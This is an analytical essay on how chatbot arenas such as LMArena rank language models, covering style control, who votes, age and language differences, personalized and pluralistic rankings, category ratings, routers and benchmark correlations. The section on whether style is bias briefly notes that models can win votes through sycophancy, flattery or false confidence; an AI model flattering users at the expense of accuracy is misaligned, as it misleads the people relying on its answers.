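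With these features added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Arena planned to add the option to all its leaderboard categories. But Huang and colleagues, whose method follows Arena's style control, use only the four features from 2024. If Arena's default view also uses only those four, a cheerful tone still raises a model's rating.

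### Why Llama 3 did well

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and its 70-billion-parameter version soon had arena ratings close to those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although those two models did better on tests such as MMLU. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation in the models' answers. They use "vibe" to mean a perceptible difference between two models' answers, such as one being more formal and the other friendlier.

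Their system has GPT-4o read small batches of battles and propose traits on which the two models differ. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each battle has more of each trait. They see every pair in both orders, and a judge whose verdict changes with the order counts as undecided. The system drops traits on which the judges disagree too much or the compared models hardly differ. It then tests how well the remaining traits predict which model wrote an answer and which answer won. Finally, it looks for new traits in the battles where it failed to identify the models.

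Compared with GPT-4 and Claude, Llama used more bold and italic text, gave more examples and joked more. It used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. It was more willing to discuss sensitive topics and commented less on ethics. Voters tended to prefer answers with more formatting and humour and less commentary on ethics, which could explain some of Llama's success.

These traits explain only part of the voting. After three rounds, they identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time but predicted the winner only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Llama's distinctive manner had a modest influence on votes. Some of the traits are also hard to call style. A user who asks a question and gets a warning about ethics instead of an answer has a substantive reason to vote for the other model.

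Dunlap and colleagues also compared technical prompts with writing prompts, which included general chat. On writing prompts, voters favoured humour and expressive emotion, and logical rigour made little difference. On technical prompts, rigour mattered most, and humour and emotion made an answer less likely to win. The traits predicted the winner less often on technical prompts (56% after one round) than on writing prompts (61%), perhaps because voters on technical prompts cared more about whether the answer was right.

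A separate experiment used only mathematics problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had solved correctly. GPT-4o's solutions still won 76% of comparisons, and excessive explanation counted against Llama's. The judges were AI models, including GPT-4o itself, so this is weak evidence about people. But it suggests that extra length can lose votes as well as win them. If so, a single length coefficient corrects too much for some prompts and too little for others, which is essentially why Arena stopped using style control for search.

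### Bias, or part of what people want

Liu (2026) analysed 140,000 battles and asked whether the best-known measure of language models is "just a style test". The question reflects the view that style is a bias. Headings and enthusiasm are easy to produce, and they can make a wrong answer look careful, as clear, friendly prose did for the café owner. A warm tone can also turn into sycophancy, where a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy.

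Others see style as part of a response's quality. LMSYS wrote that, for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". LMArena listed tone and formatting among the components of preference, alongside helpfulness. A clear layout lets a reader find what she needs. A correct summary that she can't follow may help her no more than a wrong one. In a poem or a condolence letter, style is most of what the user asked for.

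Removing the effect of voters' taste for bold text makes sense if the rating is meant to find the model that gets the most things right. It is much harder to defend if the rating is meant to measure user satisfaction, because people who enjoy a friendly, well-organised answer are more satisfied with it. The default leaderboard, which makes this adjustment, is therefore a worse measure of satisfaction than the raw votes, at least in this respect.

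The raw votes could also exaggerate how much style matters in ordinary use. Arena voters see a plain answer beside a more elaborate one and read each once. Someone who uses a single chatbot every day has no such comparison and has to read all of its long answers. A style that wins battles might become tiresome after a hundred replies, and this would not show up in the votes.

### Why the regression can't decide

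Style control can't measure how much of the preference for length is bias, because longer answers often contain more. Suppose two models meet in 100 battles, and the longer answer always has a 70% chance of winning. If A's answer is longer in 60 battles and B's in 40, A can expect to win 42 of the 60 and 12 of the 40. Those 54 wins give it a raw lead of about 28 Elo points. Length accounts for the whole lead, so style control reduces it to zero, whether voters preferred the length itself or the extra content.

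These results could arise in two ways. The longer answers may be padded, and voters may like padding. In that case A has no real advantage, and style control has correctly removed a false one. Or the longer answers may be longer because they include something useful, such as the cost of leaving a lease early, and voters may care only about that. Then A is the better model because it includes such things more often, and style control has wrongly removed a real advantage from its rating. The lengths and votes are the same in both cases, so the software must give the same rating.

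LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced the method, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The coefficients for formatting show the same problem on a small scale. The coefficient for lists is 0.111 when the regression leaves out length and 0.031 when it includes length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. Most of the apparent preference for lists was due to something that goes with length. If researchers could measure completeness and add it to the regression, the coefficient for length might shrink in the same way.

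Scale AI includes loading time in its style control and finds a positive coefficient, meaning that slower answers win more often, even though hardly anyone enjoys waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but it also accepts that the cause may be something it didn't measure. A positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with winning, whether voters like it, dislike it or don't notice it.

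The adjustment can also remove too little. If a model wins votes with flattery or false confidence, adjusting for token and header counts won't remove that advantage from its rating. We therefore can't assume that a model's true quality lies between its raw and adjusted ratings.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, recommends publishing the original and style-adjusted rankings side by side. A large difference between them shows that a model's position depends on its presentation, but not which position is more accurate. Mistral-large-2512 and gpt-oss-120b, which both format heavily, fell after the adjustment, but the study warns that this alone doesn't prove their original ranks were too high. It also recommends that arenas describe the adjustment as a choice, because it may discount some of an answer's completeness along with its style.

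Experiments could settle more than regression can. An arena could show the same text with headings and bold type to some voters and without them to others, so any difference in votes would come from the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomised trials, and *What Wins a Vote?* was still recommending them in October 2026. Length is harder to test because making an answer longer means adding or repeating something. Even a perfect experiment on formatting would show only whether headings win votes, so researchers would also have to test what readers understood to learn whether headings help.

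## Who votes, and how much users differ

Arena's voters are people who chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots and then chose to vote. The ratings can summarise their preferences accurately and still be a poor guide to what other chatbot users would prefer. How far the two differ depends on how unusual the voters are and how much users' preferences vary, because a skewed sample matters little if everyone wants much the same thing.

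### Choosing to visit, choosing to vote

Arena visitors are probably more interested in AI than most chatbot users. The operators of the French government's arena acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that their volunteers tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and that publicity through educational and institutional networks reinforces this. They warn that the votes may not reflect the preferences of people with weaker digital skills. Some visitors may also come to test the models rather than to complete a task, which affects what they ask.

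Most conversations on Arena end without a vote. *$100M in eight months* (Angelopoulos, June 2026) reports totals that work out to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Many of these conversations were with a single model and gave the visitor nothing to vote on, so the share of battles that end in a vote must be higher, but we can't tell from the totals how much higher.

Missing votes distort a rating if people with certain tastes are more likely to vote. Suppose 1,000 people each see a long answer and a short one, and half prefer each kind. If 20% of those who prefer the long answer vote, but only 10% of those who prefer the short one do (perhaps because they got what they needed and left), the long answer wins 100 votes to 50. The model that wrote it would lead by 120 points even though opinions are evenly divided.

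Arena rewards voters by revealing the models' names, which matters most to people who follow AI. The ordinary chats that Arena now turns into battles may bring in votes from people who hadn't planned to compare models, though they too can presumably leave without voting.

### What the records show about voters

The public log that Chen and colleagues studied contains 491,867 voter identifiers for about 1.8 million battles, an average of fewer than four votes each. On pairs of unchanged models, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, or dozens each, while the rest averaged two or three. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than people who had voted fewer times.

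Arena's released data include the language of each prompt but almost nothing else about the voters, such as their age, their work or how often they use AI. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore grouped voters by language in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. For the five pairs of models that divided the groups most, two language groups drawn at random in proportion to their size would prefer different models 42% to 47% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did much better against a version of Claude Opus 4, the stronger model overall, when voters wrote in languages other than English.

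These were the most disputed pairs, so the groups must have differed less on typical pairs. The differences may also have little to do with taste, since a Polish speaker may prefer Gemini because its Polish is better. Either way, a rating based on all languages can point to the wrong model for someone who uses only one.

### A sample recruited to resemble the public

Researchers can recruit and pay participants instead of relying on an arena's visitors. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. All three researchers work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research.

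The researchers sought similar numbers of people from 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in each country. Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges (the median was six), the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions, which covered task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, trust and safety, and the overall winner. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour. An AI monitor warned people who put in little effort, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings (less than 1.6% of the sample).

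This design handles the second kind of selection better than Arena does, because participants had to give a verdict to complete the task. They also had more information to judge by than Arena's early voters, most of whom voted after a single exchange.

Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to let groups differ. When a participant compares models A and B, the advantage of A is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

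Here θ is a model's general strength, and u adds up its adjustments for the participant's age, ethnic and political groups. The chances of the three verdicts are then

P(A wins) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B wins) = e^−η/Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

The number ν sets how common ties are on each question. For two equally strong models, η is zero and the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν), so a ν of 0.22 gives about 10%. If the age groups hardly differ, the fitting procedure shrinks all the age adjustments towards zero, so a few unusual votes don't create a false difference between age groups. The researchers weighted the groups to match census figures.

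Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 came second, followed by a close group that included Mistral's Magistral Medium and two versions of xAI's Grok. Khalaf and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the strongest model in the Arena votes they studied. The two sources include different sets of models, but it is reassuring that Arena's volunteers and paid participants weighted to match the census agreed on first place.

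Participants' preferences differed most by age. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more popular with older participants.

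Some of these shifts are due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were so close that a few votes could swap their places. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone should have moved the ranks by similar amounts for age, politics and ethnicity. The shifts for age were about twice as large as the others. This comparison is rough because the fitting procedure shrinks apparent noise by different amounts. Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), an earlier account based on 27 models, says the differences between groups were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

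Participants called an overall tie in only 10% of comparisons, but a tie on trust and safety in 65%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, people chose an overall winner while seeing no difference in trust and safety. The team suggested that the best models may have reached a similar standard of safety, or that the subject may not have come up in many of the conversations. Reliability is also hard to judge from a short chat, even though health was the most common topic, at 12.9% of conversations. Whichever explanation is right, an overall preference contains little information about trust.

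HUMAINE's participants were also self-selected, since they had signed up with Prolific for paid online studies. Weighting by age, ethnicity and politics can't correct for an unusual interest in technology. The study covers only short text conversations in two English-speaking countries, and it leaves out differences by education, income and gender. It is good evidence that age matters and that Arena's voters can agree with a broader group about which model ranks first, but it doesn't show how closely they would agree about lower-ranked models.

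### Does the overall ranking fit individual voters?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for disagreement between individual users. They took a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations with 20 models and 13,383 users, and kept the 115 people who had voted in at least 25 battles. These people had written an average of 59 different prompts each. The researchers ranked the models separately from each person's votes and compared that ranking with the one from everybody's votes, using only the models that the person had seen.

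Gârbacea and colleagues measured how well each user's ranking agreed with the overall ranking, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings. With Bradley–Terry ratings it was 0.04, and it was below 0.1 for 57% of users. They concluded that the overall ranking fails to capture most users' preferences and is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

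The conclusion doesn't follow, because the individual rankings are based on very few votes. Each battle shows two answers, so with 20 models, a person with 59 battles sees each model about six times on average, and a person with 25 battles sees each 2.5 times. A model that would win 64% of its battles in the long run has a 37% chance of winning no more than three out of six. So even a voter whose taste matched the average exactly would produce a jumbled ranking.

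We can estimate how jumbled it would be. With n appearances per model, the random error in a model's rating has a standard deviation of roughly e = 347/√n points. If the true ratings of the models have a standard deviation of s, the expected correlation between the voter's ranking and the true one is about s/√(s² + e²). For a voter with perfectly average taste, this gives:

| Spread of true ratings (s) | 6 appearances per model | 2.5 appearances per model |
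|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 150 points | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures ignore ties, which carry less information and would lower all of them. Most of the 115 people probably also had fewer than 59 prompts, since a few very active users pulled up the average (the highest total was 380). So an average correlation of 0.43 is near what we might see if all 115 people had the same taste. It is also consistent with real disagreement, especially if the models' true ratings were widely spread, but we can't tell from this study how much. The researchers tested whether the average correlation differed from zero, but they needed to test whether it was lower than voters with average taste would produce.

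The Bradley–Terry figure is harder to explain. Both calculations used votes from the same people, so the drop from 0.43 to 0.04 can't be due to their tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but a more sensitive method should still reflect the shared preferences that appear in the Elo rankings. The small number of battles is a more likely cause. With the researchers' settings, one battle changes a model's Elo rating by at most 32 points. Bradley–Terry has no such limit, and a model that has won every battle with a particular voter has no finite best-fitting rating. This makes the individual Bradley–Terry rankings unstable, though it is not clear that instability alone would bring the correlation so close to zero.

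The researchers also tried to predict each person's ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. On 18 people held out of the training, their error for Elo ratings was 35% lower than if they had predicted the average ratings for everyone. But they chose the model's design by its performance on those same 18 people, so the result is probably too optimistic.

The study shows that active users ask about very different things. One person's prompts covered four topics, mostly history and government, while another's covered more than 20. The study also shows that a few dozen votes are too few for a reliable personal leaderboard. The researchers could test whether the overall ranking misleads most people by simulating 115 voters with identical tastes in the same battles and checking whether the real voters agreed with the overall ranking less often than the simulated ones.

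### What users could gain from a personal choice

Instead of ranking models for each person, economists can estimate how widely tastes vary across a whole crowd. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, did this with 128,317 English-language battles that Arena released from parts of 2024 and 2025. They assume that each answer has a value V to the voter and that rejecting both answers has a value V₀. The chance of a vote for A is

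P(A) = e^V_A / (e^V_A + e^V_B + e^V₀)

The value of an answer depends on its accuracy, which an AI judge scores from 0 to 10, and on its length, formatting and tone, the model that wrote it, and the prompt. Voters can weigh these features differently, and the researchers estimate the average weight of each feature and how much it varies between voters.

Accuracy mattered most. The average user would pick an answer that scored 7 for accuracy over an otherwise similar one that scored 3 in 73% of cases, although the estimates imply that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight. Preferences about presentation varied even more around the average. The average user slightly preferred an answer with a table, but 42% of users preferred one without. About 46% disliked emoji, and only 9% preferred shorter answers.

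Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with these tastes and gave them answers from ten models to 4,916 Arena prompts. For comparison, they gave every user Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, since that model was best on average. Each of the other strategies has a win rate, the chance that a user would prefer its answer to Gemini's, with identical answers counting as half a win:

| How the answer is chosen | Win rate against always using Gemini |
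|---|---|
| The average user's favourite answer to each prompt | 54% |
| One model per user, chosen by that user's tastes | 55% |
| Each user's own favourite answer to each prompt | 65% |

For 53% of the simulated users, the best model was not Gemini. Yet giving every user their own best model raised the win rate to only 55%. Since the other 47% kept Gemini and gained nothing, those who switched would have preferred their own model's answer to Gemini's about 59% of the time. They would be somewhat worse off using Gemini instead, but not by much. The overall ranking therefore serves users better than one might expect from the 53% figure, because a user's second-best model can suit them nearly as well as their best.

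The 65% is larger partly because it comes from choosing among ten finished answers. When the researchers had Gemini answer each prompt ten times and gave users their favourite, they got about two-thirds of the gain. The rest came from using different models. A chatbot company would also need to learn each user's tastes, and in the simulation 40 comparisons per user were enough to raise the win rate to 60%. Describing the user's tastes in Gemini's prompt worked about as well as choosing among ten models, with a win rate of 68%. That result depended heavily on how much users value links, and the calculation counts a link as valuable whether or not it works.

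Fradkin and colleagues scored these personalised choices with the same equations they had fitted to the votes, without asking real users to judge them, so the gains are only as reliable as those equations. More importantly, the researchers could not tell lasting differences between people from changes in one person's wishes. If half of all votes favour tables, half the users may always want tables, or every user may want them half the time. Arena's data link few battles to the same voter, mostly within one sitting, and the researchers did not use those links. They assumed in their simulation that each user's tastes persist. If tastes mostly change from one request to the next, knowing the user would help much less than estimated.

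### Making room for minorities

Even a stable difference in taste can disappear from a single ranking. Suppose 60% of an arena's users like long answers and 40% like short ones. Three models, L1, L2 and L3, write long answers, and a fourth, S, writes short ones. The majority ranks them L1, L2, L3, S, and the minority ranks them in reverse. L1 wins 60% of its battles against every other model, and the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the majority's.

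*Pluralistic Leaderboards* proposes a rule called local stability to protect such minorities. For any shortlist of the top k models, no more than 1/k of users may prefer the same outside model to everything on the list. The rule applies at every length of shortlist, so it constrains the whole ranking:

| Shortlist | Share of users who may prefer one outside model to the whole list | Share who prefer S to the whole list |
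|---|---|---|
| L1 | 100% | 40% |
| L1, L2 | 50% | 40% |
| L1, L2, L3 | 33% | 40% |

The shortlist of three breaks the rule. Moving S up to third place fixes it, because L1, L2 and S include a favourite for everyone. The operator doesn't need to know who likes short answers or why. Any large enough group of users with similar tastes gets a model it likes near the top, and smaller groups get one further down.

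Finding such a ranking from pairwise votes is difficult, and the proven guarantee is weak. For a full ranking, the main method is guaranteed only to keep the share of dissatisfied users below roughly 64/k, where k is the length of the shortlist. For shortlists of 64 models or fewer, that limit is 100% or more, so it guarantees nothing. The method did much better in simulations. The researchers built an artificial population from Arena's votes, with one cluster of users for each of 20 categories of prompt. The new methods satisfied the rule at every shortlist length. The ordinary ranking broke it for shortlists of four and five models when users within a cluster were very similar, only for shortlists of five when they were less similar, and never when their tastes varied widely.

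These simulated users represent categories of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that real people are being excluded. The method also assumes that each user has a fixed preference order and will make more comparisons as the shortlist grows. Arena's early log had fewer than four votes per identifier, so the method would require many more comparisons from each voter.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest replacing the ranking with a mixture of models, in proportions chosen to serve the worst-served group as well as possible. When they treated all Arena voters as one group, the best mixture was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. When they separated voters by language, it also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This served the worst-served groups better and the others modestly worse. Unlike local stability, this approach protects only groups that the operator has already identified.

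A pluralistic ranking would also mean something different from Arena's current one. In the example, S would rank third even though it loses 60% of its battles against L3, which would rank fourth. The pluralistic ranking would help people who plan to try several models and keep the one they like, but a company choosing a single model for all its staff would please more of them by using the ordinary ranking.

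## Why versatile models tend to be rated higher

Arena's overall rating pools votes on leases, poems, database queries and other tasks in whatever proportions visitors submit them. A model that handles many kinds of task well can win battles across most of the site's traffic, which is a good reason to expect versatile models to rank high. The strength of the effect depends on the mix of prompts, and on whether "versatile" means performing well on average or about equally well on every kind of task.

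### An average over other people's prompts

Suppose that shares q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on of all prompts concern contracts, programming, poetry and the rest, and that P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the chances that voters prefer model A to model B on each kind. A's win rate over all prompts is then

W = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + q₃P₃ + …

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version of this formula, in which each prompt has its own win rate. It adds that the averaged win rates no longer follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so an overall rating is only the closest fit to them. With two models the fit is exact, and the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(W/(1 − W)).

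In this example, contracts make up 20% of prompts. A model that specialises in contracts leads a generalist by 400 points on those prompts and trails it by 100 on the rest. The specialist's average lead across all prompts is zero (0.2 × 400 − 0.8 × 100 = 0), so we might expect the two models to be rated equally.

| | Specialist's rating gap | Specialist's win rate | Contribution on Arena | Contribution for a user with half her work in contracts |
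|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | +400 | 91% | 20% of 91% = 18% | 50% of 91% = 45% |
| Everything else | −100 | 36% | 80% of 36% = 29% | 50% of 36% = 18% |
| All prompts | | | 47% | 63% |
| Overall rating gap | | | −21 | +96 |

The specialist ends up 21 points behind on Arena because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. The first 100 points of its lead on contracts raise its win rate there from 50% to 64%, but the last 100 raise it only from 85% to 91%. Even if it won every contract battle, it would win just 49% of all battles and stay eight points behind. Its developer would gain more by cutting its deficit on other prompts from 100 points to 72, which would bring the two models level.

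The specialist is still the better choice for a user who does half her work in contracts, because it is 96 points ahead for her. The two models suit a user equally well when contracts make up just over a quarter of the work.

A model with an uneven profile can also earn the higher rating. If it leads the generalist by 100 points on 80% of prompts and trails it by 400 on the other 20%, which are about contracts, it wins 53% of their battles. Its rating is then 21 points higher than the generalist's, although it loses ten of every eleven contract battles. Being slightly better on most prompts raises a model's rating, and a severe weakness lowers it little if few people ask about that subject.

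Weakness in one area can have little effect on a model's rating. Frick and colleagues give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A model that matched a rival on everything else but lost every SQL battle would still win 49.7% of battles overall, and its rating would be only two points lower. That difference would be too small to detect in a rating like o3's, with its 13-point confidence interval.

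### What people ask on Arena

The overall rating best suits a user whose prompts resemble everyone else's. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the prompts behind 135,634 votes on 53 models that Arena released from April to July 2025. They had one language model describe the topic of each prompt, grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters, and had a second model arrange the clusters into 53 categories, which they corrected by hand.

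Software development and AI made up about 30% of the prompts, so a model that leads another by 100 points on those subjects and trails it by 40 on everything else would have roughly the same overall rating. Someone who never programs could therefore prefer the second model in 56% of her comparisons, despite the equal ratings.

The mix of topics varies between arenas. Health was the most common topic in the HUMAINE study, whose participants were paid members of the public. In *RSI Arena*, where many voters were attending an AI conference, only 8% of the questions were about coding. The same models could therefore rank differently in each arena even if all voters had the same tastes.

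Some Arena prompts are hardly tasks. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 that contained only a greeting such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. In another 205 prompts, visitors asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a question that became popular because models used to get it wrong. The researchers warn that such repetition can distort the rankings. The effect must be small, however, because those 205 prompts are 0.15% of the total, and a model that won all of them would gain about half a point.

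Models rank differently on some subjects than they do overall. Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate in each category and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance and servers, but only 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for the visible part of websites and 0.60 for processing and analysing data.

Some of this variation is noise, because each category has far fewer votes than the whole dataset. Excluding ties, a typical model has about 70 battles in a typical category. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, having so few battles would limit the correlation to about 0.92, even with the same true order in every category. The categories above 0.93 therefore agree with the overall ranking as closely as we could expect.

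Chance is a less likely explanation for the 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing, and random errors are unlikely to favour one company's models in this way. The researchers used a language model to suggest why voters might have preferred Claude's answers there. Its explanation was accuracy and precision with structured data, and few Arena prompts require much of either.

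The largest exception was MiniMax-M1, which ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses there. The researchers checked every combination of model and category, so they were bound to find some surprising results by chance, but this one is far too large to be explained that way. An engineer choosing a model for algebra from the overall ranking alone would have overlooked MiniMax-M1.

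Jung and colleagues therefore built a tool that lets people choose and weight the categories they care about and see how the ranking changes. In effect, users replace Arena's shares in the formula for W with their own. This accounts for differences in users' tasks but not in their tastes, because the results within each category still depend on other people's votes.

### Ratings for one category or one prompt

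Arena publishes separate leaderboards for some categories, but they don't show what a model is best at. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev point out in *Polyrating* (2024) that adding 40 points to every model's programming rating would not change any forecast, because only the differences between models matter. So a model with 1,450 points in programming and 1,400 in writing is not necessarily better at programming.

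Dekoninck and colleagues fit all the categories together instead, giving each model a base rating and an adjustment for each kind of task:

R_task = R_base + β_task

The method penalises large adjustments, which makes the adjustments for each task average zero across models. A model with a positive adjustment for programming is stronger relative to its rivals in programming than it is overall. The adjustments can therefore describe a model's profile only in relation to other models, and they would not show it if every model wrote terrible poetry.

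Fitting the categories together also reduces the number of votes needed, because results on other tasks give a first estimate for a new one. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that this can cut the cost of collecting human judgments for a new task by up to 77%. Without it, narrow categories collect votes slowly. According to Frick and colleagues, a stable SQL ranking requires 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts. These prompts make up 0.6% of traffic, so Arena would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes overall to get that many.

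Frick and colleagues, who include Arena's founders, predicted a separate leaderboard for each prompt. They took a small language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that gives a strength for each of 130 chatbots. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and produce strengths that predict the winner. For example, it predicts that OpenAI's o1-mini will do much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

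The prompt mattered a great deal. In predicting 41,507 held-out votes, estimates of each model's strength on the specific prompt improved on the overall ratings by several times as much as the overall ratings improved on a coin toss. Even a perfectly accurate overall rating gives a user little idea which of two good models will do better on her next request.

The system can also average its predictions over a set of prompts, such as a company's past requests. For mathematics and for prompts in Chinese, it needed only 100 to 250 prompts, without any votes on them, to come about as close as possible to the leaderboard based on actual votes. Both categories have many votes in the training data. The system may do worse on a company's unusual requests, since its predictions depend on whatever similar prompts Arena's visitors have sent.

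One version also uses "both are bad" votes. It adds an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength of zero, and the stronger the two real models are relative to it, the lower the predicted chance that voters will reject both. A model's strength on a prompt then depends partly on whether voters find its answers acceptable, as well as on how it compares with its rivals. Unlike ordinary category ratings, this could reveal tasks that every chatbot does poorly.

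### What a router gains

Researchers can also use prompt-specific ratings to test how versatile the top model is. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues used theirs to build a router, a system that sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best on it. They entered several versions on Arena as though each were a single chatbot, and collected 8,616 votes on them. The best version scored 1,389 points, 25 more than Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest of the 34 models it could choose from.

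A 25-point lead corresponds to winning 54% of battles, the same win rate that choosing answers prompt by prompt achieved in Fradkin and colleagues' simulation. The router's gain was enough to reach first place, but it was modest. If the top model had been poor at several common kinds of task, a router that could send those prompts to other models should have beaten it easily. The router's small margin is some of the best evidence that a model at the top of Arena's ranking is good at most of what Arena's visitors ask.

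The router was imperfect, so a better one might have gained more. The single models also had weaker areas. When Frick and colleagues compared each system's score in its worst category, the best router was 51 points ahead of the best single model, twice its overall lead.

The researchers then tried their largest router on LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with definite answers. The router had learned only from votes, yet it scored higher than any of the models it could choose from, so votes on a given kind of task must contain some information about which model is more often right.

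### Do higher-rated models score higher on tests?

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks chosen by researchers, offer a different view of a model's breadth. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested four versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 160 benchmarks and paid people to compare each version's answers with those of GPT-3.5. Scores on most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences.

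However, the four versions differed mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two measures of quality would probably have agreed. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions accounted for all the correlations, but with four models there can never be more than three.

*IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including medical exams, contract analysis, news summaries and school mathematics. Arena had ratings for only 13 of these models. Among those 13, a model's average score on the tasks correlated with its Arena rating at about 0.86.

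That is a strong correlation, though with 13 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95. The models Arena's voters preferred generally had higher average scores. This doesn't mean that breadth caused their higher ratings, because scores on a single task, HotpotQA, correlated with the Arena rating even more strongly, at 0.97. HotpotQA asks questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. Scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, had almost no correlation with the rating.

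Picking the best of 44 tasks somewhat overstates how well that task predicts ratings, so HotpotQA might not predict them as well for another set of models. But if a narrow test can predict ratings as well as a broad average can, a high correlation with the average is weak evidence that the rating measures breadth.

Maimon and colleagues also used factor analysis to identify eight underlying skills that could explain why models that do well on one task tend to do well on certain others. The Arena rating correlated at 0.70 with everyday language understanding and 0.65 with specialist knowledge, but only 0.29 with graduate-level reasoning, 0.25 with following instructions truthfully and 0.12 with precision. Its correlation with a skill based on short exercises in logical inference and tests of social bias was −0.81, so models that were better at these tended to have lower ratings. An average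 of all eight skills correlated with the rating at 0.73.

The researchers conclude that Arena reflects only part of the range of skills and may undervalue some. This is plausible, but 13 models are too few to show which ones. With so few models, a correlation must exceed about 0.56 to be distinguishable from chance, and five of the eight do not. The true correlation for graduate-level reasoning could be as high as the one for language understanding.

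Their data do show that models can reach the same rating with different strengths. Two models with practically equal ratings, 1,322 and 1,316, had clearly different skill profiles. Among the highest-rated models, GPT-4o mini was strongest in specialist knowledge and Gemini 1.5 Pro in following instructions.

### Ten chatbots from the same starting model

The models in most comparisons differ in size, age and training data at once. Huang and colleagues avoided much of this variation in *RSI Arena* because their ten chatbots all began as the same NVIDIA base model, with about 30 billion parameters. AI agents trained the chatbots in late September and early October 2026. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 for its own calls to AI models. The researchers told the agents that people would judge the results, but not which tests they would use.

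The researchers gave the chatbots 20 benchmarks, 16 of them for ability and four for safety. To put different scores on one scale, they measured how much of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA's own finished chatbot each agent had covered:

progress = 100 × (score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA's score − base model's score)

A chatbot's overall progress was its median on the 12 ability benchmarks where NVIDIA's chatbot beat the base model by more than 10 points. Visitors voted online and at COLM, a conference on language models. The researchers accepted 1,291 votes and used 795 of them for the ratings, leaving out battles in which the chatbots could search the web.

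The chatbot that GPT-6 Astra trained came first of the ten on both measures, with median progress of 76%. Across all ten, the rank correlation between progress and human rating was 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. Individual benchmarks varied widely:

| Measure | What it tests | Rank correlation with human rating |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, graded by a language model | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers, graded by a language model | 0.85 |
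| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| Median answer length | – | 0.78 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| Median progress | Twelve ability benchmarks | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With ten models, only correlations above about 0.65 or below −0.65 are distinguishable from chance. The correlation of 0.73 passes this test only because of the Astra-trained chatbot. Without that chatbot, the style-controlled correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.62, which could easily be chance with nine models.

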